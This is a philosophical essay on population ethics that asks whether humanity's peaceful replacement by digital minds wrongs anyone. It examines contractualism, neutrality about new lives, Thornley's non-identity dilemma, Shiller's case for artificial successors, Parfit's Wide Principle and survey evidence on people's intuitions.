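Beard and Kaczmarek argue differently, drawing on a posthumously published paper by Parfit and earlier work by Krister Bykvist. Something can be good for a person without being better for them than the alternative. Rosa's life would be good for her. Never existing would be neither good, bad nor worse for her, because she would not be there. So people deciding whether to create her choose between an outcome that is good for her and one that is not. Parfit used this idea in a version of the broad person-affecting view, stated in terms of how much each outcome benefits people.

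In 2011 Parfit wrote that we cannot appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist and should appeal to the impartial reasons of people who do. In the later paper he accepts that possible people can give us reasons of their own. He treats the claim that every wrong needs a complainant as covering only the part of morality that tells us not to act badly towards people. On this view, benevolence also gives us reasons, including reasons to do what would be good for someone by creating them. Parfit promised to return to whether ignoring such reasons could be wrong, but never did.

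Beard and Kaczmarek try to supply the missing step. Finneron-Burns defines wronging people as failing to take their interests into account, but she applies the definition only to burdens, and people also have an interest in benefits. If Rosa exists, she is glad to be alive and has a reason to object to any principle that would have prevented her birth. Beard and Kaczmarek hold that this reason counts when people decide, even if they choose an outcome in which she never exists.

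They test this against the case of a miserable life. Most people, and probably Finneron-Burns too, think that knowingly creating a child whose life would be worse than nothing would wrong that child. Yet the child's burden comes entirely from being created, so a benefit or burden can be a ground for complaint even if it comes from being created. The example also helps with Weinberg's point. A possible person need not have an interest in existence as such, but the kind of life they would have can be in their interest or against it. A life at the neutral level is neither.

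This parallel is the weakest part of their case, since McMahan's remedy for the asymmetry was to require an actual victim, and only the miserable child is one. Beard and Kaczmarek recognize the difference and deny that it matters, but they do not show that Finneron-Burns is wrong to think it does. They concede that their arguments would not force a contractualist to accept the claims of possible people, and that excluding such claims is a legitimate position comparable to presentism or actualism. They do establish that the idea of justifying principles to individuals does not settle whether such claims count, so a contractualist who accepts premise 2 has made a choice and needs to give a reason for it.

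Finneron-Burns worries that if possible people like Rosa had claims to exist, those claims would outweigh everything else and make every act wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims may be weaker than ordinary ones, so that improving the life of someone who exists anyway could take priority over the benefit of existing. If so, and if people deciding whether to have children compare claims one at a time, as Scanlon's theory requires, the claim of a living woman who does not want to go through pregnancy and bring up a child would take priority over Rosa's claim to exist. The same would be true of every other living person who does not want a child. Peaceful replacement would then still be permissible, but the reason would be that the claims of existing people always take priority over those of possible people.

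Adding the claims together could reverse this result, because the children who would be born over a long future vastly outnumber the people alive today. But adding up such claims brings a theory much closer to the total view. The theory would also have to count possible digital minds, whose claims to exist seem no weaker than Rosa's. It would therefore give a much clearer objection to an empty world than to one full of thriving successors.

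### From each person to everyone

Many people accept the conclusion about the standard case because they accept that any couple may decline to have children, which seems to imply that all couples may. This inference is invalid. For example, any member of a village's volunteer fire brigade may go away for a week in August, but it would be wrong for all of them to go in the same week.

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick reports that common sense recognises no independent duty to marry. If anyone ought to, it is because prudence or benevolence recommends it, and law and custom leave the choice open. Later in the book, when he discusses exceptions to generally valid rules, he condemns a universal refusal to have children. He excuses the individual celibate because other people can be relied on to keep up the population, and in his day they seemed, if anything, likely to increase it too much. On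 this reasoning, the permission to remain celibate depends on most people choosing otherwise.

A defender of peaceful replacement can point out that when the whole fire brigade goes away, the people in burning houses have a complaint, whereas on premises 2 to 5 nobody has a complaint when everyone stops having children. The premises apply directly to what everyone does together, so the defender does not need to infer anything from the case of a single couple. Sidgwick and Finneron-Burns disagree about whether a wrong needs a victim, not really about the step from one to all. Sidgwick counted happiness from what he called the point of view of the universe, and for him the loss of all future happiness was enough to make an act wrong.

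A single couple's freedom not to have children supports the argument less than it appears to, because that freedom has two possible explanations. One is that the couple wrong nobody by remaining childless, which applies equally if everyone does the same. The other is that having children is so demanding and so personal that people may refuse even when there is a good reason to do it. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that something like this second explanation lies behind many people's belief that there is no duty to create happy children. It also applies, up to a point, when everyone remains childless, since a woman does not acquire a duty to become pregnant because her neighbours have all decided against it. But it shows only that nobody may compel her, or perhaps blame her. Someone who accepts it can still think that the end of humanity would be a disaster and that governments ought to do a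 great deal to make parenthood easier.

Humanity could go extinct even if some people kept having children, since estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 people to about 40,000. Suppose 100 people scattered around the world badly want humanity to continue, and everyone else is content for it to end. The 100 are free to have children, but their descendants will be too few to last, so humanity will end against their wishes. If they objected to the principle that lets everyone else decline to have children, they would be demanding that strangers bear children for the sake of their own great-grandchildren. Under Scanlon's test, that objection would probably fail. Still, the 100 are existing people who do not get what they want, so anyone who argues that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody has to say that they had no claim to what they lost.

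### From letting births end to engineering it

The standard case describes a pattern of choices without mentioning anyone who set out to produce it, but some proposals call for people to bring it about deliberately. Shiller, in a passage that Torres quotes, writes that people should "engineer our extinction" to free the planet's resources. Shiller is addressing humanity as a whole, but in practice a few people might engineer it on behalf of everyone else.

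Suppose a small group put a harmless contraceptive in the world's water supply. Nobody dies early or feels any pain, and no child exists who could complain. The group has still wronged nearly everyone alive by taking a decision that belonged to them. The case satisfies premises 2 and 5 as fully as the standard case does, but not premise 3. In contractualist terms, the group relies on the principle "A few people may arrange that others cannot have children", which is much easier to reject than "Anyone may decline to have children". Even people who never wanted children can reject the group's principle, since they have an interest in being able to change their minds.

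Persuasion is harder to judge. A group that wins people over with honest arguments wrongs nobody, but one that spreads false reports that all children born after next year will be in constant pain wrongs the people it deceives, even though each of them in a sense chooses freely. In between are cases like a company that designs artificial companions so agreeable that people lose interest in having families. Its customers have a complaint if the company conceals how the product works on them or exploits weaknesses they would want to be rid of. They have no complaint if they understand the product and simply prefer it, even if the company's founders hoped from the start that humanity would die out, because by premise 1 a hope wrongs nobody. Similarly, someone who runs an honest family-planning clinic in the secret hope of ending the species does nothing wrong on this view, as long as the patients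 get what they came for. Readers who find this hard to believe have a reason to doubt premise 1.

People might agree to have no children but disagree about what should replace them and who should choose it. Faggella, as Torres quotes him, defines a worthy successor as one that "you" would gladly prefer to see in control of the government, but some people would not prefer it. If a few developers handed over the government while those people were alive, those people would lose a say in how they live, and the peaceful end of births would not answer their objection. If the handover came only after the last human death, nobody would live under a government they had rejected. An objection would then have to rest on a claim that survives the person's death, as people assume their wishes do when they make a will.

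## Neutrality about new lives and its costs

The argument that peaceful replacement wrongs nobody is little help in choosing humanity's successors. It relies on the idea that children who are never conceived lose nothing. People who accept that idea usually also accept neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. If neutrality is true, successors' happiness would be no reason to create them.

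### Machines that feel nothing

Suppose the last humans can leave behind 10 billion digital minds with wonderful lives, 10 billion machines that do the same work but feel nothing, or no machines at all. The 8 billion people now alive fare equally well in all three cases. Neutrality implies that a world with the wonderful lives is no better than an empty one. A world with the unfeeling machines is no better than an empty one either, since nothing is good or bad for them. Replacing the unfeeling machines with happy minds would only add good lives, so neutrality also implies that thriving successors are no better than unfeeling ones.

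Anyone who excuses replacement by happy digital minds on the grounds that it has no victims must also excuse replacement by machines that feel nothing, because in both cases the same children go unborn and the same 8 billion people live out their lives. This is awkward for most people who hope for digital descendants, since many of them would call a world without inner life worthless.

A defender might reply that the argument is only meant to show that replacement is permissible. A person can think both endings permissible and still hope for the happy one. But this hope has the same standing as Smart's preference for a universe of two million happy beings, which Narveson called a matter of taste. A developer who did not share that taste could leave consciousness out to save money and do nothing wrong.

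Most living people presumably care what comes after them, so building unfeeling machines might go against their wishes. That gives some reason to prefer thriving successors, but if the last generation did not care, it would make no difference whether the successors felt anything.

Under a rule like Narveson's, anyone who creates people should create the happiest they can. The rule favours minds with a welfare of 90 over different minds with a welfare of 50. But a developer who builds a machine that feels nothing has created nobody, and so has not broken the rule.

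The defender could also hold that conscious happiness has impersonal value. This ranks thriving successors above unfeeling ones, but for the same reason it ranks thriving successors above an empty world. Having no victims would then no longer be enough to excuse ending humanity.

### Broome's contradiction

Neutrality also has trouble with the easier comparison between happy successors and happier ones. Suppose that a world where successors live at a welfare of 50 and a world where the same successors live at 90 are each exactly as good as an empty world. Two worlds that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so these two must be equally good. But every successor is better off at 90. Even a person-affecting view, as Arrhenius states it, therefore implies that the world at 90 is better, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally good.

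The usual repair is to drop the claim of equality and hold that the world with successors is neither better nor worse than the empty world, nor equal to it. Some ordinary comparisons seem to work this way. A person may find a week of walking neither better nor worse than a week of concerts. Adding a free lunch improves the walking week but need not make it better than the concerts, as it would if the two weeks had been exactly equal. In the same way, the world at 90 can be better than the world at 50 while neither is better or worse than the empty world.

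The repair has a cost, which the table illustrates. It assumes that there are as many successors as living people.

| Outcome | Welfare of each living person | Welfare of each successor |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 80 | No successors exist |
| Modest successors | 80 | 10 |
| Shared world | 60 | 60 |

Neutrality implies that the world of modest successors is not worse than the empty world, because it only adds lives worth living. The shared world is better than the world of modest successors, because the same individuals exist in both and welfare in the shared world is higher in total and equally distributed. If the shared world were worse than the empty world, the world of modest successors would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So the shared world is not worse than the empty world, even though every living person has 20 less welfare there.

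Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, wrote that neutrality of this kind can swallow up bad things. Harvard University's summary of his book on the subject, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, calls it "greedy" and notes that it no longer allows anyone to ignore changes in population. The losses can be large. Suppose each living person has a welfare of 80, and there are 79 successors for each of them, with a welfare of 1. A world in which everyone, human and digital, has a welfare of 2 is equal and has a slightly higher total, 160 for each group of 80 instead of 159. By the same steps, it is not worse than the world without successors, although the welfare of the living has fallen from 80 to 2. A defender can limit the damage by denying that adding lives with a welfare as low as 1 is neutral, but any cut-off above zero means that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse.

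Mogensen shows that neutral lives can also cancel gains. Suppose a plan raises the welfare of the living from 80 to 90 and creates successors at 10. The result is worse than a world in which the living and the successors all have 80. By neutrality, that world is not better than one in which the living have 80 and there are no successors. The plan therefore cannot be better than the world without successors, even though every living person gains from it. Anyone who accepts neutrality but thinks humanity is valuable for other reasons has a similar problem, because the neutral lives of future people might cancel that value too.

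Several philosophers accept greediness. Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), and Wlodek Rabinowicz both think a believer in neutrality can reasonably deny that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), Rabinowicz argues that neutrality is defensible if correctly interpreted.

Frick later proposed instead that how good an outcome is depends on which other outcomes are available. If people could have brought about the shared world, then choosing the world of modest successors is unjust to the successors, and that injustice makes their world worse than the empty one. The argument about the shared world then fails at its first step. Mogensen objects that the same three outcomes might come about without anyone choosing them, in which case there would be no injustice. This objection has less force in the case of replacement,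 which people would choose, but it is still odd that a world should be worse because a different one was possible.

Broome himself rejects neutrality. In *Cost-benefit analysis* (2000), he concludes that there can be only one neutral level of lifetime welfare, and that adding a person below it is bad. If the level were 30, successors at 50 would be better than an empty world, and successors at 20 would be worse, even if they were glad to be alive. He adds that the level may be very vague, so that over a wide range adding a person is neither determinately good nor determinately bad. This vagueness brings back something close to neutrality, but he thinks it has incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis.

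### Thornley's dilemma

People who ask whether an act wrongs anyone can avoid much of this. In the shared world each living person has lost 20 and can complain about that, whether or not the world as a whole is worse. So a defender of peaceful replacement could give up neutrality as a claim about the value of outcomes and keep it as a claim about what is permissible.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues against person-affecting views, which he defines as those on which, all else being equal, people are allowed but not required to create someone who would have a good life. His argument uses three cases, in which Amy and Bobby are possible people and the numbers are their welfare.

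| Case | Options |
|---|---|
| One-Shot Non-Identity | Create Amy at 1, or create Bobby at 100 |
| Expanded Non-Identity | Create Amy at 1, or create Bobby at 100, or create both at 10 |
| Two-Shot Non-Identity | First create Amy at 1 or nobody. Later, with that choice fixed, create Bobby at 100 or nobody |

Thornley calls a view narrow if it permits creating Amy in the one-shot case, and wide if it requires creating Bobby. Many philosophers have come to accept the narrow verdict, so he asks what a narrow view implies in the expanded case.

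The view might still permit creating Amy alone at welfare level 1. But the agent could have created her at 10, and the only other effect would have been that Bobby also existed at 10. A defender might say that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby at 100 but no reason to create Amy alone, because Bobby would then not exist.

A narrow view might instead permit creating both at 10, which would allow an agent to reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to create Amy with a mediocre life. Even the total view, which critics often fault for sacrificing some people to make room for more, forbids this, because the two lives at 10 add up to only 20.

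The only permissible choice left is to create just Bobby, at 100. Creating only Amy was permissible in the one-shot case, but adding the option of creating both makes it wrong, even though creating both is itself wrong. Thornley compares this to an old joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter says there is also cherry.

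Necessitarians accept the first two of these results, since nobody exists in all three outcomes. People who minimise complaints accept the third result. On their view, Amy at 1 has a complaint of 9, because she could have had 10. Bobby at 10 has a complaint of 90, and Bobby at 100 has none. So for them the extra option matters because it gives Amy a complaint she would not otherwise have had. Thornley replies that the agent cannot be switching for Amy's sake, because after the switch she never exists, and that it cannot be for Bobby's sake either, because then the agent would have had to create him in the one-shot case as well.

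The reply is not decisive. A person who knows they cannot keep a promise should not make it, even if nobody benefits from their silence, because making it would wrong someone. Of the three results, this one seems the least damaging to a narrow view. Defenders of that view still have to explain how to avoid the conclusion that everyone should remain childless, a risk for any view that aims to minimise complaints.

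Wide views require creating Bobby in both the one-shot and the expanded case, so they avoid the trilemma, but they have difficulty with the two-shot case. Suppose someone creates Amy and, years later, decides not to create Bobby. A person-affecting view permits each choice taken separately, but together they have the same result as creating Amy in the one-shot case, which a wide view forbids.

If the sequence is permissible, morality depends on trivial details. Thornley imagines one lever that creates Amy and another that prevents Bobby's existence. A person may pull one and then the other, but if someone lashes the levers together so that they move only as a pair, the choice becomes one-shot and pulling them is wrong. If the sequence is not permissible, a woman who had a child with a barely good life decades ago must now have another child if that child would be happier. A woman who once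 declined to have a very happy child may not now have one whose life would be slightly less happy but still wonderful.

Thornley argues that no wide view can avoid both problems. Suppose that neither tying the levers together nor a person's past choices affect which acts are wrong. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied, so it is also wrong when they are not. It is therefore wrong to pull the second lever after pulling the first. Since past choices make no difference, it is wrong to pull the second lever even without having pulled the first. Pulling it means declining to create Bobby, so people are required to create him.

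Olle Risberg suggests that lashing the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. A defender can then say that creating only Amy is permissible when all four combinations are available. Thornley thinks this goes against the spirit of a wide view, since someone with four buttons could permissibly choose the barely good life over the wonderful one. Other defenders appeal to resolute choice, the idea that people should adopt a permissible plan and stick to it. Thornley accepts that past choices may matter in other cases, but thinks that here they affect nobody whose interests are at stake, because Amy already exists and Bobby's life would be the same whatever happened earlier. Thornley briefly mentions a third possibility, that the sequence is wrong although neither choice in it is. This rejects the most doubtful step in his proof, the inference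 that pulling the second lever is wrong because pulling both is wrong.

Peaceful replacement can be a one-shot or a two-shot case. Suppose the machines would have barely good lives, at welfare level 1, and the children people would otherwise have had would live at level 100. If a treaty made people choose between machines and children, the case would be one-shot, and wide views would forbid choosing the machines. If one generation built the machines and a later one stopped having children for unrelated reasons, the case would be two-shot, and some wide views would permit it. Yet both cases would end with the same machines existing and the same children never being born. The standard replacement case is probably closest to Risberg's, because people could have both children and machines, or neither.

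Thornley concludes that, all else being equal, people are required to create those who would have good lives, and that governments should do more to prevent human extinction. All else is rarely equal for couples, who bear the burdens of pregnancy and of raising a child. Creating thriving digital minds would satisfy this requirement just as well as creating human children with equally good lives, so the argument counts against leaving the world empty or to unfeeling machines, but not against leaving it to happy successors.

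### One miserable life in a hundred

If the successors suffer, people who accept the asymmetry have an objection that neutrality does not obviously cancel. Suppose that humans leave behind 10 billion digital minds, and that 1 in 100 of them has a miserable life. That is 100 million lives at a welfare level of, say, −50, and 9.9 billion at 80. On the total view, the good lives contribute 792 billion and the miserable ones subtract 5 billion, so the outcome is far better than an empty world. Someone who accepts the asymmetry and adds up what remains counts the good lives as zero, so the total is −5 billion, which is worse than an empty world or one containing only unfeeling machines. On this reasoning, a careful developer should make sure that the successors feel nothing, since even one miserable mind in 10 billion would make the outcome worse than an empty world.

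The same reasoning counts against human births. Suppose that another 10 billion children are born, and that only 1 in 1,000 of them has a miserable life at −50. Those 10 million miserable lives total −500 million, which is a tenth as bad as the digital future but still worse than if nobody had been born. A person who rejects digital minds because 1 in 100 would be miserable must also reject having children, unless something other than the number of miserable lives separates the two cases. This is Holtug's last generation again, except that humanity could now be replaced with unfeeling machines, which by this reasoning would be better than letting it continue.

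Some people think that adding happy lives, though neutral in itself, can offset the badness of adding a miserable one. Mogensen gives an argument for this with two added people, one miserable and one happy, which also works for groups of 100. Suppose 100 digital minds all have a wellbeing of 50, and compare this with a mixed outcome in which 99 of the same minds have 80 and one has −50. The miserable mind loses 100, while the others gain 30 each, or 2,970 in total. If the gains outweigh the loss, the mixed outcome is better. Neutrality implies that an empty world is not better than one with 100 minds at 50, so it is not better than the mixed outcome either.

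This argument depends on the judgement that the gains outweigh the loss. Someone who thinks that making 99 good lives better cannot make up for putting one person in torment will reject it, whether the 100 are machines or children. Anyone who accepts it cannot rule out human births or digital minds simply because some lives will go badly.

A defender of human births can object to digital ones by pointing to how the misery comes about. Parents whose child's life turns out badly have usually taken reasonable care, and could not have had any child without some risk. A developer may be able to test a design and stop after one copy if something is wrong with it. If developers do not do this, they wrong the minds that suffer as a result, even if those minds make up a smaller share than miserable humans do. Copying also changes the risk, because a single flaw in a widely copied design could make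 almost every successor miserable at once, while human misfortune is spread over separate lives. Mogensen reports the view that digital minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad because they may be cheap to copy reliably.

Any estimate of how often digital lives would be miserable is a guess. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents did not agree on whether the overall welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative, though their answers leaned slightly towards positive. Optimists expected people to design digital minds to do well, or the minds to modify themselves. Pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Caviola and Saad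 warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. Given their disagreement about average welfare, these experts could not assure us that only 1 in 100 digital minds would be miserable.

### Do people share the intuition?

Much of the support for neutrality comes from its seeming obvious, so it matters whether non-philosophers find it obvious. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Two of the experiments tested neutrality directly, and all the participants in those two were American.

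In the first study, 157 people imagined a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They then rated how the world would compare if one person at +100 were added and, separately, if one person at −100 were added, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Someone who accepts neutrality should answer 4 for the happy person, and someone who also accepts the asymmetry should answer below 4 for the unhappy one.

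In the second experiment, 369 participants each considered only one person, happy or unhappy. Some imagined adding that person to an empty world, and others to a world of 10 billion neutral people. Participants could also answer that the question made no sense or that they did not know, but fewer than 2% did. The average ratings were as follows.

| World before the addition | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
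|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that a happy person made the world better and an unhappy one made it worse, by about the same amount, with no statistically significant difference between the two effects. This is evidence against both neutrality and the asymmetry. *The psychology of population ethics*, a discussion of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that people were considering more than the value of the added person's life. But participants thought a happy person made the biggest difference in the empty world, where there is nobody else to benefit. That case is also the closest to the choice between thriving successors and no successors.

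Many participants could have answered exactly 4 even where the average was 4.74. The experimenters did not preregister either experiment, and a sample of 157 people can miss a modest asymmetry. Participants also judged whether a world was better, not whether anyone had a duty to bring it about, so the results bear more on Broome's version of neutrality than on the permission that Thornley attacks.

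In other experiments in the paper, people gave more weight to suffering. In one, 474 participants said what share of a population would have to be happy for it to be better that the population existed than not, if happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture. The average answer was about 75%. In another, 278 participants were told that the happy and unhappy experiences were equally intense, and the average fell to about 61%, though the most common answer was 51%. According to *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns against suffering, people asked when they would push a button to create a new world wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. That is almost exactly the ratio in the digital future with 1 miserable life in 100.

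A further 789 people chose between two civilisations that differed only in size. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. So people who think it good to add a happy person may not want as many happy people as possible, and may not welcome a vast population of digital minds.

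The economist Dean Spears had earlier tested the asymmetry by describing a couple undecided about having a third child. In two studies, with 232 and 186 participants, about three-quarters said that the prospect of an especially good and happy life was an ethical reason to have the child, and that the prospect of a bad and unhappy one was a reason against. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave answers that fit the asymmetry. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, objects that the prospect of a good life might have mattered to participants because it removed worries about illness or offset other reasons against having the child. He also points out that in later studies, where Spears had people rate different qualities of life, no more than about 47% counted even the best one in favour of having the child. Spears answered in *Reply to Aaron* that no questionnaire is perfect,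 and that he had meant only to test whether the asymmetry rests on a robust and widely shared intuition. Aaron's points give reason to doubt the three-quarters figure, but they do not show that most people accept the asymmetry.

The second neutrality experiment repeated the main finding of the first, but independent replications are lacking. Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, summarises two reviews of the paper that his organisation commissioned, and reports that a search for follow-up studies found none. An anonymous reviewer doubted that choices between whole populations reveal anything but guesses, and pointed out that in another of the experiments fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness. The other reviewer, Stijn Bruers, is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expects their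 answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, and suggests asking whether they would still prefer one population to another once a third became available. Thornley finds it very strange that preferences change in this way on narrow views, and nobody has yet tested whether ordinary people's preferences do the same.

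## Whether person-affecting reasons can favour replacement

If peaceful replacement wrongs nobody, it is permissible to let it happen. But that is no reason to bring it about, because continuing to have children usually wrongs nobody either. Anyone who recommends replacement has to point to some good it would do. Shiller points to the lives of the successors, which he expects to be much better than human lives.

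### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in any morally relevant respect they choose, including consciousness, emotion and creativity. He also assumes that they will find it comparatively easy to leave out humanity's defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they cannot have, treat each other cruelly and hold arbitrary prejudices, but a designer starting afresh need not copy any of this. Shiller does not try to prove that machines could be conscious, and suggests only that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, a machine built from them could act just as we do, and we would feel considerable pressure to think that it had experiences too.

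His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He argues for it from the more widely accepted Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which holds that people should not improve their own lives by imposing far greater losses on future generations, even if this too changes who will live. For example, most of us think we could not justify continuing to heat the climate for profit by pointing out that the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision.

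Shiller argues that anyone who accepts a ban on harming the future should also accept a duty to improve it, because nobody can find a sound line between the two. Our choices determine who will live in the far future, so we can rarely make any particular future person worse off. The line therefore can't rest on the difference between making people worse off and failing to make them better off. A ban on lowering future well-being can then only be a ban on choosing a lower level over a higher one, and the same reasoning tells in favour of choosing the higher level. A critic might reply that we must not push the future below its present course but need not push it above. Shiller doubts that the future has any such course when so much depends on what we choose. That answer is weak in the case of replacement, because people who do nothing unusual will go on having children, which looks like a clear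 default.

He adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any large policy, since nearly all of them do some damage in the long run. This shows that benefits must be able to offset harms, but Shiller also needs benefits to give people a reason to act when there are no harms to offset, which the argument does not show.

He also compares his principle with procreative beneficence, the ethicist Julian Savulescu's view that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, but Shiller extends the idea to parents who could have either a biological child or an artificial one with better prospects, and thinks it makes no moral difference that one would be silicon. He prefers his own principle because it covers every later generation, and a lasting utopia would give people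 a much stronger reason to make way than one fortunate generation would.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, argues that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations, since parents may have some reason to want the best child possible without being morally obliged to try to have one. Savulescu and Kahane, in *Understanding procreative beneficence*, answer that the principle is not an absolute obligation, and compare its force to that of "you should give your child the best education". They accept that it commits them to impersonal reasons, but hold that person-affecting reasons are stronger. If the reason for replacement is also impersonal, then on this view it would carry less weight than the reason to prevent an equal loss to people now alive.

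Shiller concludes that once people can design creatures that have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, people should bring about the extinction of the human race and spend the resources on these successors. He does not justify imposing this on living people against their wishes, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. The last humans would have to be able to live in relative comfort, and he thinks the company of their artificial progeny would help. Anyone who wanted natural children could have them. He claims only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, leaving open whether it is an obligation and allowing that people who refuse it may do nothing wrong.

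### His replies, and the exits he leaves

Imperfection may make human lives better, since achievements need obstacles. Shiller agrees that they do, but thinks it extremely unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. Parents do not teach their children to be bad with money to make their later solvency more meaningful. If limits improve a life, a designer could give humanity's replacements the best ones, including the best lifespan.

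He answers the suggestion that medicine could perfect humans instead by saying that it will probably be easier to build new lives than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of land. He tells those who value human beings for their diversity that designed creatures could vary far more, and that a few small communities of humans could remain for diversity's sake. This concession means that he recommends drastically shrinking humanity rather than ending it.

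Shiller's point about land depends on more than he admits. Suppose medicine made human lives exactly as good as digital ones. The only advantage of digital minds would then be that the same resources could support more of them, which matters only to someone who thinks more good lives are better. Shiller declines to say why the future matters. He mentions that we may have reason to produce as many very happy people as we can, or reason only to make sure that whoever will exist is as well off as possible. The land argument depends on something like the first view. On the second, efficiency doesn't matter, and people who left an empty world would also do nothing wrong.

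He accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we can make artificial minds, or that we could know we had made them. He calls this reasonable but precarious, because it leaves the moral question unanswered if the science changes. They could hold that humans have an irreplaceable value, though he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that this value is our naturalness. Or they could hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

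That last option is open to more philosophers than he suggests. As Thornley notes, many accept the narrow verdict that people may create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100, so they have no need to accept Shiller's principle. Nor do they have to think that future people count for little, since they can still object to creating miserable lives and to harming people who will exist whatever we do.

### Sixty, ninety or nobody

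Suppose the 8 billion people now alive can choose among three futures and will fare equally well in all of them. In the first, humanity continues and 10 billion more people live at a welfare of 60. In the second, 10 billion digital minds replace humanity and live at a welfare of 90. In the third, no one exists after the people now alive.

Apart from the people now alive, nobody exists in more than one of these futures, so none of the futures is worse for anyone than another. Narrow views therefore permit all three.

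A narrow person-affecting view that permits replacement also removes Shiller's reason for it. He says that replacement would "greatly benefit future generations", but on a narrow view a benefit has to go to someone who would otherwise have had less. The digital minds would otherwise not have existed, and the human children who might have been born instead never exist to gain or lose anything. On Shiller's principle, well-being matters whoever has it, so he adds that people should act on the principle even if this changes who will exist. He applies similar reasoning to wild animals, and finds it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

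So a person cannot use a narrow view to excuse the end of human births and then use Shiller's principle to recommend creating digital successors. If the welfare of possible digital minds counts, so does the welfare of possible human children. Shiller can accept this, because 90 is more than 60. But he then has to defend replacement by showing that the successors' lives would be better, and can no longer rely on the claim that replacement has no victims.

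A narrow view can favour ending births if the living gain by it. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. On a narrow view, the extra centuries are a reason for this choice, and there is no reason against it. Parfit thinks they would act wrongly, because their choice would probably be much less good for them than humanity's survival would be for the many people who would have followed.

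Danaher offers a gentler reason of this kind in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks artificial offspring would add meaning to our own lives, partly by providing a collective afterlife, meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. Human children provide this too, so his reason favours digital minds over an empty world but gives no obvious ground for preferring them to human children.

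### Existence as a benefit

Parfit thought narrow principles deeply mistaken, but he wanted to keep the idea that outcomes matter because of how they affect people. He therefore treated existence as a benefit, as Beard and Kaczmarek do with Rosa. Some things, such as football teams, are good only in comparison with others. Parfit argues that a life worth living is good in itself, as friendship is.

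Parfit argues that if misery can be bad for a person without comparison to any alternative, happiness can be good for a person in the same way. He allows at most that our reasons not to harm people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. A defender of the procreation asymmetry can accept all of this, including that a happy life would benefit the person who lives it, and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to create that life.

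Under Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. In the example, thriving successors benefit people most, continuing humans less, and an empty world not at all. The principle restores Shiller's reason in person-affecting terms. It also gives a reason against leaving the world empty, which narrow views lack.

Parfit argues against counting only people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. In one of his examples, there are three possible outcomes. In the first, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25, and Mary never exists. In the third, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10, and neither Mary nor Kate exists. If we count only people who exist in both outcomes, the second is better than the first because Kate gains ten years, and the third is better than the second because Ruth gains five. Together,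 these two improvements reduce the total years of life from 120 to 40. A series of partial replacements, each slightly better for whoever remained, could make outcomes progressively worse in the same way.

The Wide Principle becomes harder to apply when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. In Parfit's final version, the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Both considerations favour 10 billion digital minds at 90 over 10 billion humans at 60. They conflict when the choice is between those humans and 100 billion digital minds at 10, because the machines have more welfare in total (1,000 billion against 600 billion) but each human has six times as much as each machine. Parfit hoped that giving weight to both considerations would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but *On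 Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* (2020) argues that even the best version of the principle cannot avoid it. If so, the principle implies, as the total view does, that enough barely happy machines would be better than a flourishing humanity.

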